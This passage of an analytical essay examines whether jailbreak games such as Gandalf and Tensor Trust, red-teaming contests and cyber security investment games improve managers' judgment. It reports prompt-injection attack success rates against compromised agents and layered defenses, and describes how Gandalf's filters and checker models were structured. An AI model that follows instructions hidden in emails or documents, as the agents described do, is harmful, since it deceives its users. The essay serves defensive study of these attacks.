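The result for earlier problems with AI is the study's best evidence that people learn from AI failures. In the full sample, people who reported such problems also trusted AI less than those who did not (3.65 against 4.30 on a five-point scale), though they were almost as confident in their own ability. But the question also counted people who had only heard of problems. People who were already wary may also find more faults in everyday use and be more willing to answer "unsure" in an experiment.

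Li and colleagues found that people over 35 and well-educated people noticed less. Executives tend to be both, which is a reason for concern. But Li and colleagues recruited from a research website and did not report results for managers, so this is not a finding about executives.

They also found that IT professionals noticed less often than other people under all three warnings, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". With the disclaimer, for example, the rates were 6.8% for IT professionals and 9.6% for others. By a rough calculation, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers gave the programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. Still, these results give no reason to think a board could safely leave the checking to its most technical member.

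### More trust after a missed attack

People who missed the attacks often said at the end that they trusted AI more than before. One teacher used to think AI output needed two or three checks, "but this was just fine". Warnings may have made this worse. Among people who noticed nothing, those who had seen reminders or alerts often reported a larger rise in trust, and one said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". Similarly, some employees in the phishing trial by Lain and colleagues took a training page as a sign that they were protected.

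After each task, the questionnaire told these participants about the manipulation and asked how serious it would be in real life, but this did not stop many of them from trusting AI more. Some may have skimmed the question, or thought an attack staged by researchers was irrelevant to the AI they normally use. Others may have found the agent so useful that the attack hardly mattered to them. A facilitator who walks participants through what they missed might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

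The timing of that question also weakens another of their findings, that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more safely. Participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. They gave the rating after learning about the manipulation, so it doesn't show that they understood the danger while working.

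Among people who got alerts, those who noticed an attack rated the experience 3.96 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 4.59 for those who noticed nothing. Feedback forms would therefore not have shown that people were missing attacks, and an organizer who keeps the sessions executives enjoy most could end up keeping those in which they notice the fewest attacks.

### Does being deceived make people more careful?

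Li and colleagues think hands-on adversarial play changes how people perceive AI risk, and they propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely learn from failure. Their main evidence is participants' answers to the question "Will you be more cautious when using agentic systems in the future?" Over 90% of those who had noticed an attack and had reminders or alerts answered yes.

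The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "deceived users", but in the results section it describes people who had noticed an attack, the least deceived people in the study. The figure therefore can't show that falling for an attack makes people careful. Trust rose among those who missed the attacks, which suggests that falling for one can make people less careful.

The evidence is weak even for the people who noticed attacks, of whom there were probably only a few dozen across the two groups. They had started out more skeptical, with an average trust of 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96 for the rest, and were more likely to have had problems with AI before. Their skepticism could explain both why they noticed and why they promised to be careful. Asking a yes-or-no question about caution just after three attacks were revealed also encourages people to say yes.

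The study did not test later whether participants kept their promise to be more careful, and it had no comparison group that did the same tasks without attacks. Its other results give little reason to rely on such promises. If people who say they often check AI output notice no more than people who don't, a stated intention to be more careful is a poor predictor of what they will notice.

HAT-Lab's records might offer a better test. Because the questionnaire revealed the manipulation after each task, everyone began the second and third tasks knowing that the agent had already deceived them. If people learn from that experience to notice attacks, they should have done better on the third task than on the first, after adjusting for difficulty. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison. An improvement might reflect only greater suspicion, but it would be evidence that people's behavior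 changed.

### No trial with decision makers

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned managers, directors or senior officials to play or not play a jailbreak game and then measured how well they judged AI risk. Li and colleagues randomly assigned only the warning each participant saw. Every participant encountered compromised agents, so the study had no comparison group without that experience. Researchers have studied managers in security investment games, but players in those games buy defenses rather than attack a chatbot.

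Jailbreak games may still help executives, even without a trial to show it. Kim and colleagues' participants described losing a naive faith in chatbots, which might benefit many executives. But anyone who sells such a session as proven to improve a board's judgment is relying on interviews with a few dozen people, most of them young, about what they had just done.

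## What game records show about simple defenses

Records of millions of attacks from jailbreak games are good evidence of how much a simple defense can withstand. A single instruction or filter stops some players but lets many others through. Combining different safeguards stops far more players, though a few still win, and it makes the system somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

Lakera's *Gandalf* (2024) reports over 40 million prompts and password guesses from more than a million people, or about 40 per person, so each player sees very little of what the records contain. The records show players' attacks but not what players came to believe about AI.

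### Gandalf's seven levels

Each level of the original game has an instruction to the model and up to two checks, one on the player's message and one on the model's reply. Mathys (2023), in *You shall not pass*, an engineer's account of the game from inside Lakera, describes all seven:

| Level | Instruction to keep the secret | Check on the player's message | Check on the model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
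| 1 | No | None | None |
| 2 | Yes | None | None |
| 3 | Yes | None | A filter blocks any reply containing the password |
| 4 | Yes | None by itself | A second model reads the message and reply and looks for leaks |
| 5 | Yes | A filter blocks two forbidden words | None |
| 6 | Yes | A second model blocks questions about the password | None |
| 7 | Yes | Filter and second model | Filter and second model |

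The levels don't get steadily harder. Mathys calls level 4, which is guarded by a second model, one of the hardest in the game. Level 5 drops that model and has only a two-word filter, although ITWeb's reporter described new defenses going on top of old ones. Level 6 was so easy that it surprised the designers, whose second model turned out to be too lenient. Only level 7 combines the earlier safeguards.

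### Two wrong lessons

When level 4 blocks the trick that beat level 3, the new safeguard has stopped only a trick that the player chose for a different defense. An adaptive attacker would now look for another trick, as the player is about to do. After seeing new safeguards work a few times, though, the player may conclude that a company can stop everyone by adding enough simple filters.

At least one player seems to have drawn a lesson of this kind. In March 2026, the software-testing company Tricentis set Gandalf as a challenge for a webinar audience and asked for their main insight. Someone who had reached level 8, a bonus level, suggested collecting all the successful prompts to block similar ones. This is close to the phrase-blocking that David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against.

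A player with little time may draw the opposite lesson from the early levels and decide that no defense works, because a direct question beats level 1 and players often beat level 2 within minutes. Level 1 has no defense, though, and level 2 has only a single sentence. Beating them shows that a model with a secret needs more protection than that, but it is not evidence about better defenses.

The lesson a player takes from the game may depend on where they stop. An executive who gets stuck on level 4 has seen a defense hold, while a colleague who faces the same defenses with more skill, luck or patience may finish level 7 and have beaten them all.

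### Beaten 200,000 times

Lakera's *While GenAI Adoption Surges, Report Shows Security Preparedness Lags* (2024) reports that 200,000 of more than a million players had passed all seven levels. The winners took 45 minutes on average to beat level 7.

The defenses stopped about four players in five but were still beaten 200,000 times. How strong that makes them depends on how many people attack and how much damage one success does. If ten typical players attacked a company's chatbot that had the same defenses, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would succeed. That risk might be tolerable if an attacker could only get a discount code, but not if they could get a patient's records.

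The average level was a much weaker defense than the whole series. If every level had let through the same share of the players who reached it, that share would have been about 79%, so each level would have stopped only about one player in five. Some of those players probably quit out of boredom, so even this figure may overstate how well the defenses worked.

Lakera's figures vary. Mathys says only 8% of players got past level 7, but that seems to date from the game's first weeks. A month before the press release, Lakera said almost 17% had reached the final level, which would match 200,000 winners among 1.2 million players. The share may have grown as players shared solutions, but none of these pages explains how the company counted.

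### HackerOne's contest

In September 2025, HackerOne, which organizes security testing by outside hackers, and Hack The Box, a hacking-training company, ran a ten-day contest in which players attacked 11 AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 98.2% of active players solved the first task and 34.1% solved the last, which required getting private performance reviews out of a system with rules about who could see them.

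Both percentages cover only active players, meaning those who solved at least one task, so a high rate on the easiest task is almost guaranteed. Among all 504 people who registered, 42.3% solved the first task and 14.7% solved the last. The 34.1% solve rate for the last task makes its defense look stronger than it was, because 47 of the 217 active players never opened that task. Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it, some by routes that the designers had not intended.

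Bozdemir and Bertollo conclude in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, their summary for HackerOne, that "layered defenses still win". The last task did stop more people than the others, but 74 people still got the confidential reviews within ten days, which a company would hardly consider a win. The tasks also differed in more than the number of safeguards, so the contest can't show how much of the difference was due to layering.

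### What layers add and what they cost

Pfister and colleagues provide better evidence on layered defenses, because they ran a randomized trial inside Gandalf. In October and November 2024, they assigned each of 15,402 players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three chatbot tasks: open-ended assistance, summarizing text, or talking only about wizards.

With the open-ended assistant, 89.3% of players got the password when there was no defense, and 62.4% got past a short instruction. They then faced a word filter, a second model acting as a checker, and a long, detailed instruction, in random order. 24.4% of players beat all three. The last level combined the three defenses, and 0.7% of players beat it.

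That 0.7% is 2.9% of the players who had beaten the three defenses separately. That group probably includes people who never attacked the last level, so the 2.9% probably makes the combined defense look stronger than it was. The paper also gives failure rates for individual sessions, meaning one player's attempts at one level. At the last level, 78% of sessions failed with GPT-4, 81% with GPT-3.5 and 100% with GPT-4o-mini. These rates suggest that about one in five players who attacked the combined defense on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 beat it.

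The trial also measured how often each defense wrongly blocked legitimate requests. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary requests and 60 borderline ones, such as a question about how to protect a password. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Defense | Attack sessions that failed | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | Borderline requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
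| Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and second model | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction, word filter and second model | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The long instruction seems to work better alone than in combination with the other safeguards. This is probably because only people who had beaten all the other defenses reached the combination, so it faced the best attackers. Game records often have this problem, because the players who reach the last level are not a representative sample of those who started.

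The table also does not prove that a long instruction is the best simple defense. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the second model, and they warn against ranking types of defense by these results. For the first three weeks of the trial, a bug put a wrong password into the long instruction alongside the real one. They believe this made little difference but did not check.

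A separate test gives clearer support for layers. Pfister and colleagues sent the last message from each session to all three separate defenses. Only 14.5% of these messages were blocked by all three, and each defense caught some attacks that the other two missed. Layers therefore help when they work in different ways, whereas three lists of forbidden words would probably miss many of the same attacks.

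The word filter caused most of the disruption to users. With GPT-4, it blocked about a quarter of the borderline requests, both alone and combined with the other defenses. A filter like this could make an IT help desk's chatbot nearly useless, because users often ask about passwords, but it would rarely affect a restaurant's chatbot. The combined defense was more disruptive with GPT-3.5, the weakest model, blocking 11% of ordinary requests and 42% of borderline ones.

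Long defensive instructions made the models' answers shorter and changed their content, even when the models didn't refuse. A count of blocked requests doesn't capture these side effects, and an executive playing Gandalf wouldn't notice them because every player is an attacker.

Two other measures made attacks harder. Players solved fewer levels when the chatbot had a narrower job, averaging 1.0 to 1.3 against the summarizer and 1.5 to 2.0 against the open-ended assistant, depending on the model. In a simulation, ending a session after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all three defenses, though it would also cut off some legitimate users. Players of the original Gandalf don't encounter this defense because they can send as many messages as they like.

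### When players write the defenses

Gandalf's players only attack, but players of Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023, also had to defend. Each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024). The model had to say "access granted" to anyone with the right code and refuse everyone else, so a player couldn't win by blocking all messages. The released records contain 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defenses.

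In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed these records and found that 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded. Each account had a history showing the full text of the attacks against it, so a player could see how someone had broken in.

Many accounts were inactive, and their owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. When they returned, they changed the defense within that week in 78% of cases, usually by rewriting the instructions. Similar attacks on the same account succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. The success rate of those attacks against other players barely changed, which suggests the owners' changes helped.

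The new instructions often didn't help enough. The exact text that had caused the break-in worked 86% of the time before the change and 36% of the time after it. Players could have found many of these failures by testing the new instructions against that text, which the game allowed. But owners tested the attack, or one like it, on their own defense within a week in only 42% of the cases where they returned.

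The records also show that a defender reassured by a near miss would usually have been wrong. Sometimes the model began its reply with "access granted" but added other words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. In 58% of these cases, the same attacker broke in within the next hour, almost always with a different text.

When an attack beat a player, the player reused it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with about 1% for near misses. This shows that many players recognized a working attack, but not that they understood why it worked. Chen and colleagues call reuse a trace of learning rather than learning itself, and they don't know whether players opened the attack history. Nearly all the reuse came from people who were already attacking others, so it is weak evidence about an executive who plays for an afternoon.

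Specialists who wrote defenses for a 2024 contest did no better at stopping every attack. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes 44 defenses that the organizers accepted after checking that the chatbots were still useful. Attackers started 137,063 chats and bypassed every defense at least once.

### How newer defenses hold up

The models in Tensor Trust and the 2024 Gandalf trial are now old. Newer models resist attacks better but are still not safe. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models working as agents. The attackers hid instructions in material such as emails and documents, and had to keep the user from noticing anything wrong. Of their 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

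Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. An executive who learned from a game that "nothing works" would miss that difference, which matters a great deal when choosing a supplier. But it would also be wrong to conclude that good models are safe, because at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts.

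An attack that works against one model also won't necessarily work against another. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a Chinese model, but against none of the closed models in the contest. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Extra defenses around a model have a similar record. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others reported that adaptive attackers could break published defenses that had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

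In NCSC guidance from December 2025, David C wrote that it was "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. He compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command in its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which parts are commands and which are data. A language model does not separate the two, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

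David C therefore advises organizations to plan for some attacks succeeding. They should limit what the system can do and watch for failed attempts to use its tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If an organization can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology. Players don't learn this from Gandalf, where only a password is at stake and they move on to another level.

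### Who runs the games

Several of these games belong to companies that sell AI security. Lakera advertises Lakera Guard, its product for protecting AI applications, on the page where people play Gandalf. In *AI Adoption Surges, Security Preparedness Lags Behind*, Lakera's chief executive, Haber (2024), cites the 200,000 winners as evidence that anyone can now hack AI and concludes, "We need AI to protect AI." The wins show that ordinary people can beat Gandalf, but not that a company should respond by buying another AI product rather than, say, giving its chatbot access to less data.

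Lakera said in 2025 that Gandalf had produced more than 50 million data points and was one of the sources its research team draws on. The company has also released a larger game, Agent Breaker, in which players attack ten AI applications, according to GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf*. These applications should resemble the products a board has to approve more than a password-guarding chatbot does.

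HackerOne also has an interest, since it sells the kind of testing its contest promotes. Gray Swan AI, which employs several of the researchers behind the 2026 contest, sells AI security services. These interests don't make the companies' figures wrong. Lakera's researchers published the attacks from their trial and reported how often their own defenses blocked legitimate users, so outsiders can check much of their work. University researchers led Tensor Trust, and they also found many weak defenses.

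Companies' claims about what players learn deserve more doubt, because attack records can't support them. Lakera's *Build AI security awareness with Gandalf* markets the game as staff training that can help firms comply with the EU's AI Act. It reports that 73% of players applied what they learned to their work, but omits how many people answered, who they were and what they were asked. Even if the figure is right, it could include players who only added a list of forbidden words to their company's chatbot.

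## How managers and directors play security investment games

Records of jailbreak games contain very little about managers or directors, so researchers have studied their security decisions with security investment games, in which players spend a limited budget on defenses and then find out which attacks got through. Security specialists have not reliably done better in these games than managers or other players, and recordings show specialists misunderstanding the defenses they were buying. Few researchers have tested whether playing improves later decisions, and those who did looked only at later runs of the same game.

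### Defending a power plant

The best-studied game of this kind is Decisions and Disruptions, which Frey, Rashid and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. A team of two to six people takes charge of security at a small hydroelectric company. A Lego board shows its two sites, a plant with turbines and an office with the email server and website. Both sites are connected to the internet without a firewall.

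The game has four rounds, each representing two months:

1. The game master, who runs the session, gives the team $100,000. Unspent money carries over to the next round.
2. The team discusses ten possible purchases and agrees on what to buy. Antivirus software, staff training and a firewall for either site cost $30,000 each. Security cameras and network monitoring cost $50,000 per site.
3. Two of the purchases provide information. A threat assessment ($20,000) describes the likely attackers and their methods. An asset audit ($30,000) finds weaknesses in the company's own systems and unlocks five more defenses, such as software updates and encryption.
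4. The game master announces which attacks the team stopped and what damage the others did.

Buying everything would cost $500,000, and the team receives only $400,000, so it always has to leave something out.

The attacks follow a fixed script that players never see. In one sequence, criminals steal an office password by phishing in round 1, take control of the server in round 2 and copy the database in rounds 3 and 4. Staff training blocks the first step, network monitoring blocks the second, and either monitoring or encryption blocks the database theft. Most attacks show no signs at first, so a team without the right defense may not discover a break-in until the damage is done.

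Teams get a point for each of 33 attacks they stop. Attacks by foreign governments don't count, because Frey and colleagues think a company like this should deal with common threats first. That is sensible advice, but it means the score partly measures whether players share the designers' priorities. For example, a team that buys cameras in round 1 to keep out a foreign spy gets no points for doing so.

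### Experts who were surer but no better

Frey and colleagues ran the game with 43 people in 12 teams. Four teams had a background in security, four in other areas of computer science, and four in management. Security teams had the two lowest scores, 22 and 26. The management teams scored between 27 and 29, and the other computer science teams between 27 and 31.

With four teams in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The group labels also overstate some participants' experience. Only four of the 11 "managers" came from industry, and the other seven were students, as were seven of the 16 security experts.

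Frey and colleagues report that managers and security experts favored technology over staff training, while computer scientists preferred training. They gave each team 4 points for buying training in round 1, one point fewer for each later round, and 0 for never buying it. Computer scientists averaged 3.0 points, security experts 2.5 and managers 1.25. The security experts bought training only about half a round later than the computer scientists, so the two groups' strategies barely differed.

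The managers put off buying training, and one of their teams never bought it. A gap as large as the one between managers and computer scientists would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but the researchers made 21 such comparisons, so one result like this is unsurprising. The same caution applies to the security experts' apparent preference for network monitoring, which the designers had priced high to make it seem advanced.

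The researchers measured confidence by counting remarks in which players praised or doubted their own decisions. The security experts expressed few doubts, and when attacks got through, they tended to blame the budget or the situation. Managers and computer scientists were more willing to admit mistakes. The team with the best score, a group of IT engineers, expected a disaster until the end.

Confidence hurt two of the security teams. The lowest-scoring team, four PhD students, refused to buy the threat assessment because, as one said, "We are security experts". They bought encryption and monitoring early, while simple attacks got through to an office with untrained staff and no firewall.

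The second-lowest team, made up of professional consultants, showed what Frey and colleagues call tunnel vision. Its senior engineer decided at the start that the company's data had little value. The team bought a threat assessment that described data theft and lost some data in round 2, but still put off encryption. It encrypted the databases after two bigger thefts in round 3, too late to stop the attacks already under way.

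In another team of consultants, a member with decades of experience persuaded the others to encrypt the databases, which prevented the same two thefts. Both teams followed a senior specialist, so seniority would not have helped a director choose between the two specialists' advice.

In *So if Mr Blue Head here clicks the link*, Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2020) used the recordings of these 12 teams to study how they talked about risk. Players talked mostly about weaknesses in the company's systems, and less than 1% of their discussion of risk concerned which particular assets were in danger. Sometimes teams began with a risk and looked for a defense, as security standards recommend. At other times they began with a product and asked what it might be good for, much as directors do when they hear a vendor's presentation before discussing what could go wrong.

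### Board members among 948 players

*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a much larger set of games, 208 sessions that a large public organization ran over 16 months for companies, police forces, government departments and others. The 948 players included 65 company executives and directors. The organization had rewritten the attacks to match a British government scheme for basic security and added fines and other financial losses.

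In all, 30% of teams went bust, and the rest lost an average of $165,000. The table shows results for teams with at least one member from each group.

| Team included | Number of teams | Went bust | Average loss of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level executive | 44 | 38% | $156,000 |
| Manager | 38 | 29% | $150,000 |
| Risk specialist | 62 | 30% | $151,000 |
| Cyber security specialist | 80 | 26% | $173,000 |
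| Technical staff | 35 | 43% | $152,000 |

None of these groups did significantly better or worse than average after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Teams with mixed backgrounds did no better than teams from a single profession; 32% of the mixed teams went bust, compared with 28% of the single-profession teams.

These results don't show that executives are as good at the game as specialists. With only 44 teams, a rough 95% confidence interval for the executives' 38% runs from 24% to 52%, so they could be slightly better than average or a good deal worse. Nearly all the executives also played alongside people from other professions, and the only team made up entirely of board-level players went bust.

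Skill may also matter little in this game. All 208 teams bought both firewalls and the asset audit at some point, and 207 bought staff training, so teams differed mainly in timing and in their later purchases. Shreeve and colleagues suggest that the game may be so accessible that experience gives no advantage. That would make it convenient for training a group with mixed experience, but a poor test of whether a board can do without specialist advice.

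### Buying defenses without knowing what they do

Shreeve and colleagues also transcribed the discussions in eight of the games and found that players often misunderstood what they were buying. All eight teams consisted of security specialists. Noise had ruined the other 13 recordings, so the examples below are not evidence of what executives misunderstand:

- **Firewalls:** Most teams bought them with hardly any discussion of what they would protect. One player thought a good firewall might attract attackers, because it would suggest that the company had something worth stealing.
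- **Threat assessment:** Several teams expected it to reveal the company's own weaknesses, although the card said it described attackers. They needed the asset audit for that.
- **Network monitoring:** Several teams discussed using this expensive product instead of firewalls, antivirus software and staff training, as if advanced technology made the basics unnecessary.
- **Antivirus software:** One team wanted to add a layer of it rather than update old systems, which would have left the systems' known flaws in place. This team lost more than any other that avoided going bust.
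- **Staff training:** After a ransomware attack, one team decided that training would deal with the problem and again did without antivirus software. Malware hit it again in the next round.

Some of this confusion may come from terminology, since people use terms such as "threat assessment" and "asset audit" interchangeably. The organization knew this, and its game masters told teams to read both cards carefully. The idea that a firewall attracts attackers is harder to explain this way.

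One player bought firewalls for a different reason, which was to avoid blame. If an attack succeeded in the first few months, the boss would ask why there weren't any. The player understood the defense well enough, and wanting to avoid blame is reasonable for an employee, but it is a poor guide to what the company needs. Executives may have the same motive when they approve a well-known AI safeguard.

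Shreeve and colleagues criticize teams both for overreacting to attacks and for ignoring them. Many teams bought cameras for the plant right after a break-in there, which the researchers call a knee-jerk response. But one team that ignored the break-in never bought cameras, so it didn't notice when an intruder came back for a hidden device that recorded keystrokes. A data breach followed. In this game, buying the cameras was the right decision even if teams made it in a hurry.

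*Making Sense of the Unknown* (2023) analyzes the discussions of seven teams of senior managers, all from one organization, as they played Decisions and Disruptions. The managers knew little about cyber security, but they used logic and ordinary risk management, and their reasoning closely resembled what security standards recommend. This suggests that managers can question a proposed defense sensibly without first becoming specialists, though sound reasoning doesn't guarantee good purchases.

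*Decision-makers' understanding of cyber-security's systemic and dynamic complexity* describes security experts playing a board game about security decisions at a bank. Those who did poorly tended to overreact to events instead of planning ahead, and did not always realize how badly they were doing.

### Defenses that take time to build

A firewall in Decisions and Disruptions works as soon as the team pays for it, but real defenses take time to build. *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development* (Jalali, Siegel and Madnick, 2018) examines whether managers allow for this delay. It uses a simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which each player runs the security of a company with 100 computer systems for five simulated years.

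Each year, the player decides what share of the IT budget to spend on prevention, detection and response, up to 5% on each. These capabilities grow gradually. Meanwhile, the company's systems move through four states. A safe system becomes vulnerable, an attack compromises it, the company detects the attack, and a repair makes the system safe again. The number of safe systems that become vulnerable each month is:

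N / (6 × (1 + P))

If all 100 of a company's systems are safe and its prevention level is 0, about 17 become vulnerable in a month. That number falls to about 8 at level 1 and about 3 at level 4, but it never reaches zero. A player who pays only for prevention will therefore still have compromised systems and no way to find or repair them.

Players try to make as much profit as possible during a run that includes five attacks. Early spending on security lowers profit at first and pays off only when the attacks come. Players who wait for an attack before spending earn more in the first months, but then lose more than they saved. A board that judged a security chief by first-year profits would therefore reward waiting, even though it earns less overall.

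The researchers compared 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with 29 master's students who had none. On level one, the attacks always came at the same times and with the same force, while on level two their timing and force were random. Players had ten minutes on each level to complete as many runs as they liked, and they completed 1,479 in total.

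The professionals' best scores did not differ significantly from the students' on either level. Jalali and colleagues conclude that experience had not given professionals a better understanding of delays. However, the comparison was a little unfair to the professionals, because the median student completed 12 runs on each level and the median professional about nine, and more runs give more chances of a high best score. The safest conclusion is that 15 years in the field gave no visible advantage in a short simulation.

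The professionals who improved fastest on level one were among the slowest to improve on level two. Jalali and colleagues think these professionals had found spending patterns that suited the fixed attacks but did not work once the attacks became random. Part of this reversal may be chance, since people who do best once usually do less well the next time. But the six students who improved fastest on level one fell much less in the ranking, which gives some support to the explanation based on spending patterns.

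One participant said that the best level of investment was very difficult or even impossible to determine when attacks were random, "something that many senior executives still need to understand". An executive would learn more from understanding this than from memorizing a budget that won the game.

### Did the professionals learn from repeated runs?

Jalali and colleagues say they did. Their evidence is the correlation between the number of runs a player completed and the player's best score:

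| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Level one (fixed attacks) | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Level two (random attacks) | 0.32 | 0.34 |

They report that only the professionals' correlations were statistically significant and conclude that experienced people were better able to learn the value of investing early. But the students' correlations were slightly higher, so the table isn't evidence that professionals learned more. By the usual test, a correlation of 0.39 among 29 people would be significant too.

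More seriously, a player's best score tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the player learns nothing. Someone who rolls a die 12 times has an 89% chance of getting at least one six, compared with 42% for someone who rolls it three times. Each player's scores from one run to the next would be better evidence of learning. Some players clearly improved in the paper's plots of these scores, but the researchers base their claim about learning on the correlations.

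In *Revolutionizing Board Cyber-Risk Management Using Collaborative Gaming*, Delvecchio, Zeijlemaker and colleagues later used the same simulation to measure improvement more directly. They gave it a display like a roulette table so that people without a technical background could follow it. Seven groups and three people playing alone each completed ten runs. The researchers measured success as profit divided by the number of vulnerable and compromised systems. Results generally improved over the runs, and groups did better than individuals.

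Three people are too few to show that groups are better in general. The statistical test that most strongly favored groups also treated each run as independent evidence, although each player or group supplied ten runs. More importantly, the attacks were identical in every run, so players could improve by remembering when they came. The level-two results in the earlier experiment suggest that this improvement may not last when the attacks change, and Delvecchio and colleagues propose random attacks for future versions. Despite the paper's title, the players were employees with various roles and levels of experience, not a company's board.

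### The right amount in the wrong places

In *Balancing Risk and Reward in Cybersecurity Investment Decisions*, a newer MIT paper aimed at executives, Kim, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) used a simulation game to identify five areas in which poor decisions often contribute to harmful cyber events. They recommend that executives rethink how they manage these risks.

*Optimizing cyber investments by solving the risk-reward paradox*, a poster by the same five researchers, reports results from 72 participants. Spending about 8% of IT costs on security seemed best, but that amount could lead to low risk and high profit or to high risk and low profit, depending on how players divided it and when they spent it. Players did better if they balanced prevention, detection and response, and if they shifted money from prevention to the other two over time. Some ways of dividing the 8% could make the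 company's whole security strategy collapse.

The 8% figure comes from a simulated company, so it isn't a benchmark for a real one. The finding about how players divided the money is more useful to directors, because they couldn't tell the good outcome from the bad one by checking only the total security budget.

Two other studies found that experienced people struggle in such simulations. *Results from the cyber-security game* covers 16 sessions with 132 security specialists and managers, in which a defender's ability to learn from attacks had a large effect on the company's resilience and finances. *Unraveling the dynamic complexity of cyber security* reports that 56% of experienced decision makers at a Fortune 500 company made suboptimal decisions in a game. A suboptimal decision can still be good, since it may fall only slightly short of the best one.

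### When security competes with everything else

Players of Decisions and Disruptions can spend their money only on security, but a real board could spend it on other things. Stsiampkouskaya, Kundu and colleagues (2025) designed the board game *Threats & Trade-offs* to include that choice. Players run a start-up that sells a device for reading data from smart pills. In each round they draw an investor card, divide their money among product development, marketing, security and other needs, and then draw an attack card. To win, they must have £200,000, 15 customers and no debts.

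The first test involved 32 postgraduate students in seven teams. Some teams bought defenses early, while others waited for attacks. The researchers describe one team's purchase of multifactor authentication as recency bias, because it followed an attack that this defense would have stopped. They cite another team's refusal to buy staff training as an example of optimism bias. "We've been lucky with the draws," a player explained.

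The second team's reasoning was clearly wrong. Players return each attack card to the deck, so earlier luck does not make the next attack less likely. The first team's decision is harder to fault. Players start the game without knowing which attacks exist, so an attack they have just suffered is one of the few they know about, and it can happen again. To call a response biased, researchers need to show what a well-informed player would have done with the same information.

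One player said the team had bought so much security because they were playing a game. The player said that in real life they would have looked for customers first, because a company without any has little worth stealing. In the game, an attack card comes up every round, and players soon notice. Frey and colleagues tried to check whether players were making decisions this way by asking teams to justify each purchase in writing. Of 117 justifications, 109 treated the company as if it were real. But the game master had told players to think that way, so the players may have written what they thought the game master wanted. Generous spending in a game is therefore weak evidence that a director would approve the same spending at work.

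### Revealing decisions or improving them

Most researchers use these games to observe how people decide, which requires only a realistic problem and a good record of what players do. Others use them to improve decisions, which is harder to show because researchers also have to measure what players do after the game.

| Study | Players | Evidence on later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | 43 students and professionals | None; managers rated their own learning |
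| Shreeve and colleagues (2021) | 948 people, 65 of them board-level | None |
| Jalali and colleagues | 38 professionals and 29 students | Later runs of the same game, some with random attacks |
| Delvecchio and colleagues | About 100 people in various roles | Later runs of the same game with the same attacks |
| Stsiampkouskaya and colleagues | 32 students | None; players described what they had learned |

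All 11 managers in Frey and colleagues' study said they had learned at least a few things about cyber security, and five said they had learned a lot. This suggests the game appealed to them, but it doesn't show that they would spend a real budget any better.

The second level of the MIT simulation comes closest to testing transfer, since players had to use what they had learned under new conditions. But they were still playing the same game a few minutes later, and the professionals who learned fastest mostly failed to keep up their progress.

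Researchers can study whether training changes how people do their jobs. Shreeve and colleagues cite a study by Rock Stevens and others, who taught a method of risk analysis to 25 members of New York City's Cyber Command. Afterwards, 20 of them used threat modeling (systematically working out who might attack and how) in their own work. The study tested a course rather than a game, but it measured the kind of change that organizers of executive games hope for.

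Top executives are also rare in this research. *Scenario-Driven Assessment of Cyber Risk* reports that studies of high-level security decisions have mainly involved security managers, rather than executives who deal with other departments at the top of an organization. The 65 board-level players in the 208 sessions are a useful exception, but the transcripts that would show how they think are missing.

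### How far a security budget resembles an AI decision

Some of these findings probably apply to AI. Directors who fund safeguards for a chatbot also have limited money, rely on specialists and see products whose names suggest more protection than the products provide. A team that expects a threat assessment to reveal the team's own weaknesses makes much the same mistake as a board that expects a filter on users' messages to catch instructions hidden in a CV. Both would see the mistake if they asked which attack the defense stops, and at what point.

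David C's advice to plan for some prompt injections succeeding also fits the MIT finding that players did better when they balanced prevention with detection and response. An executive who has watched a late investment fail in the simulation may find that advice easier to accept.

Defenses in Decisions and Disruptions are much more dependable than a chatbot's. Once a team has bought the right defense, the attack fails every time, and the attackers never change their script in response. Players used to this might assume that buying a safeguard ends the threat, which is dangerous when an attacker can adapt and keep trying.

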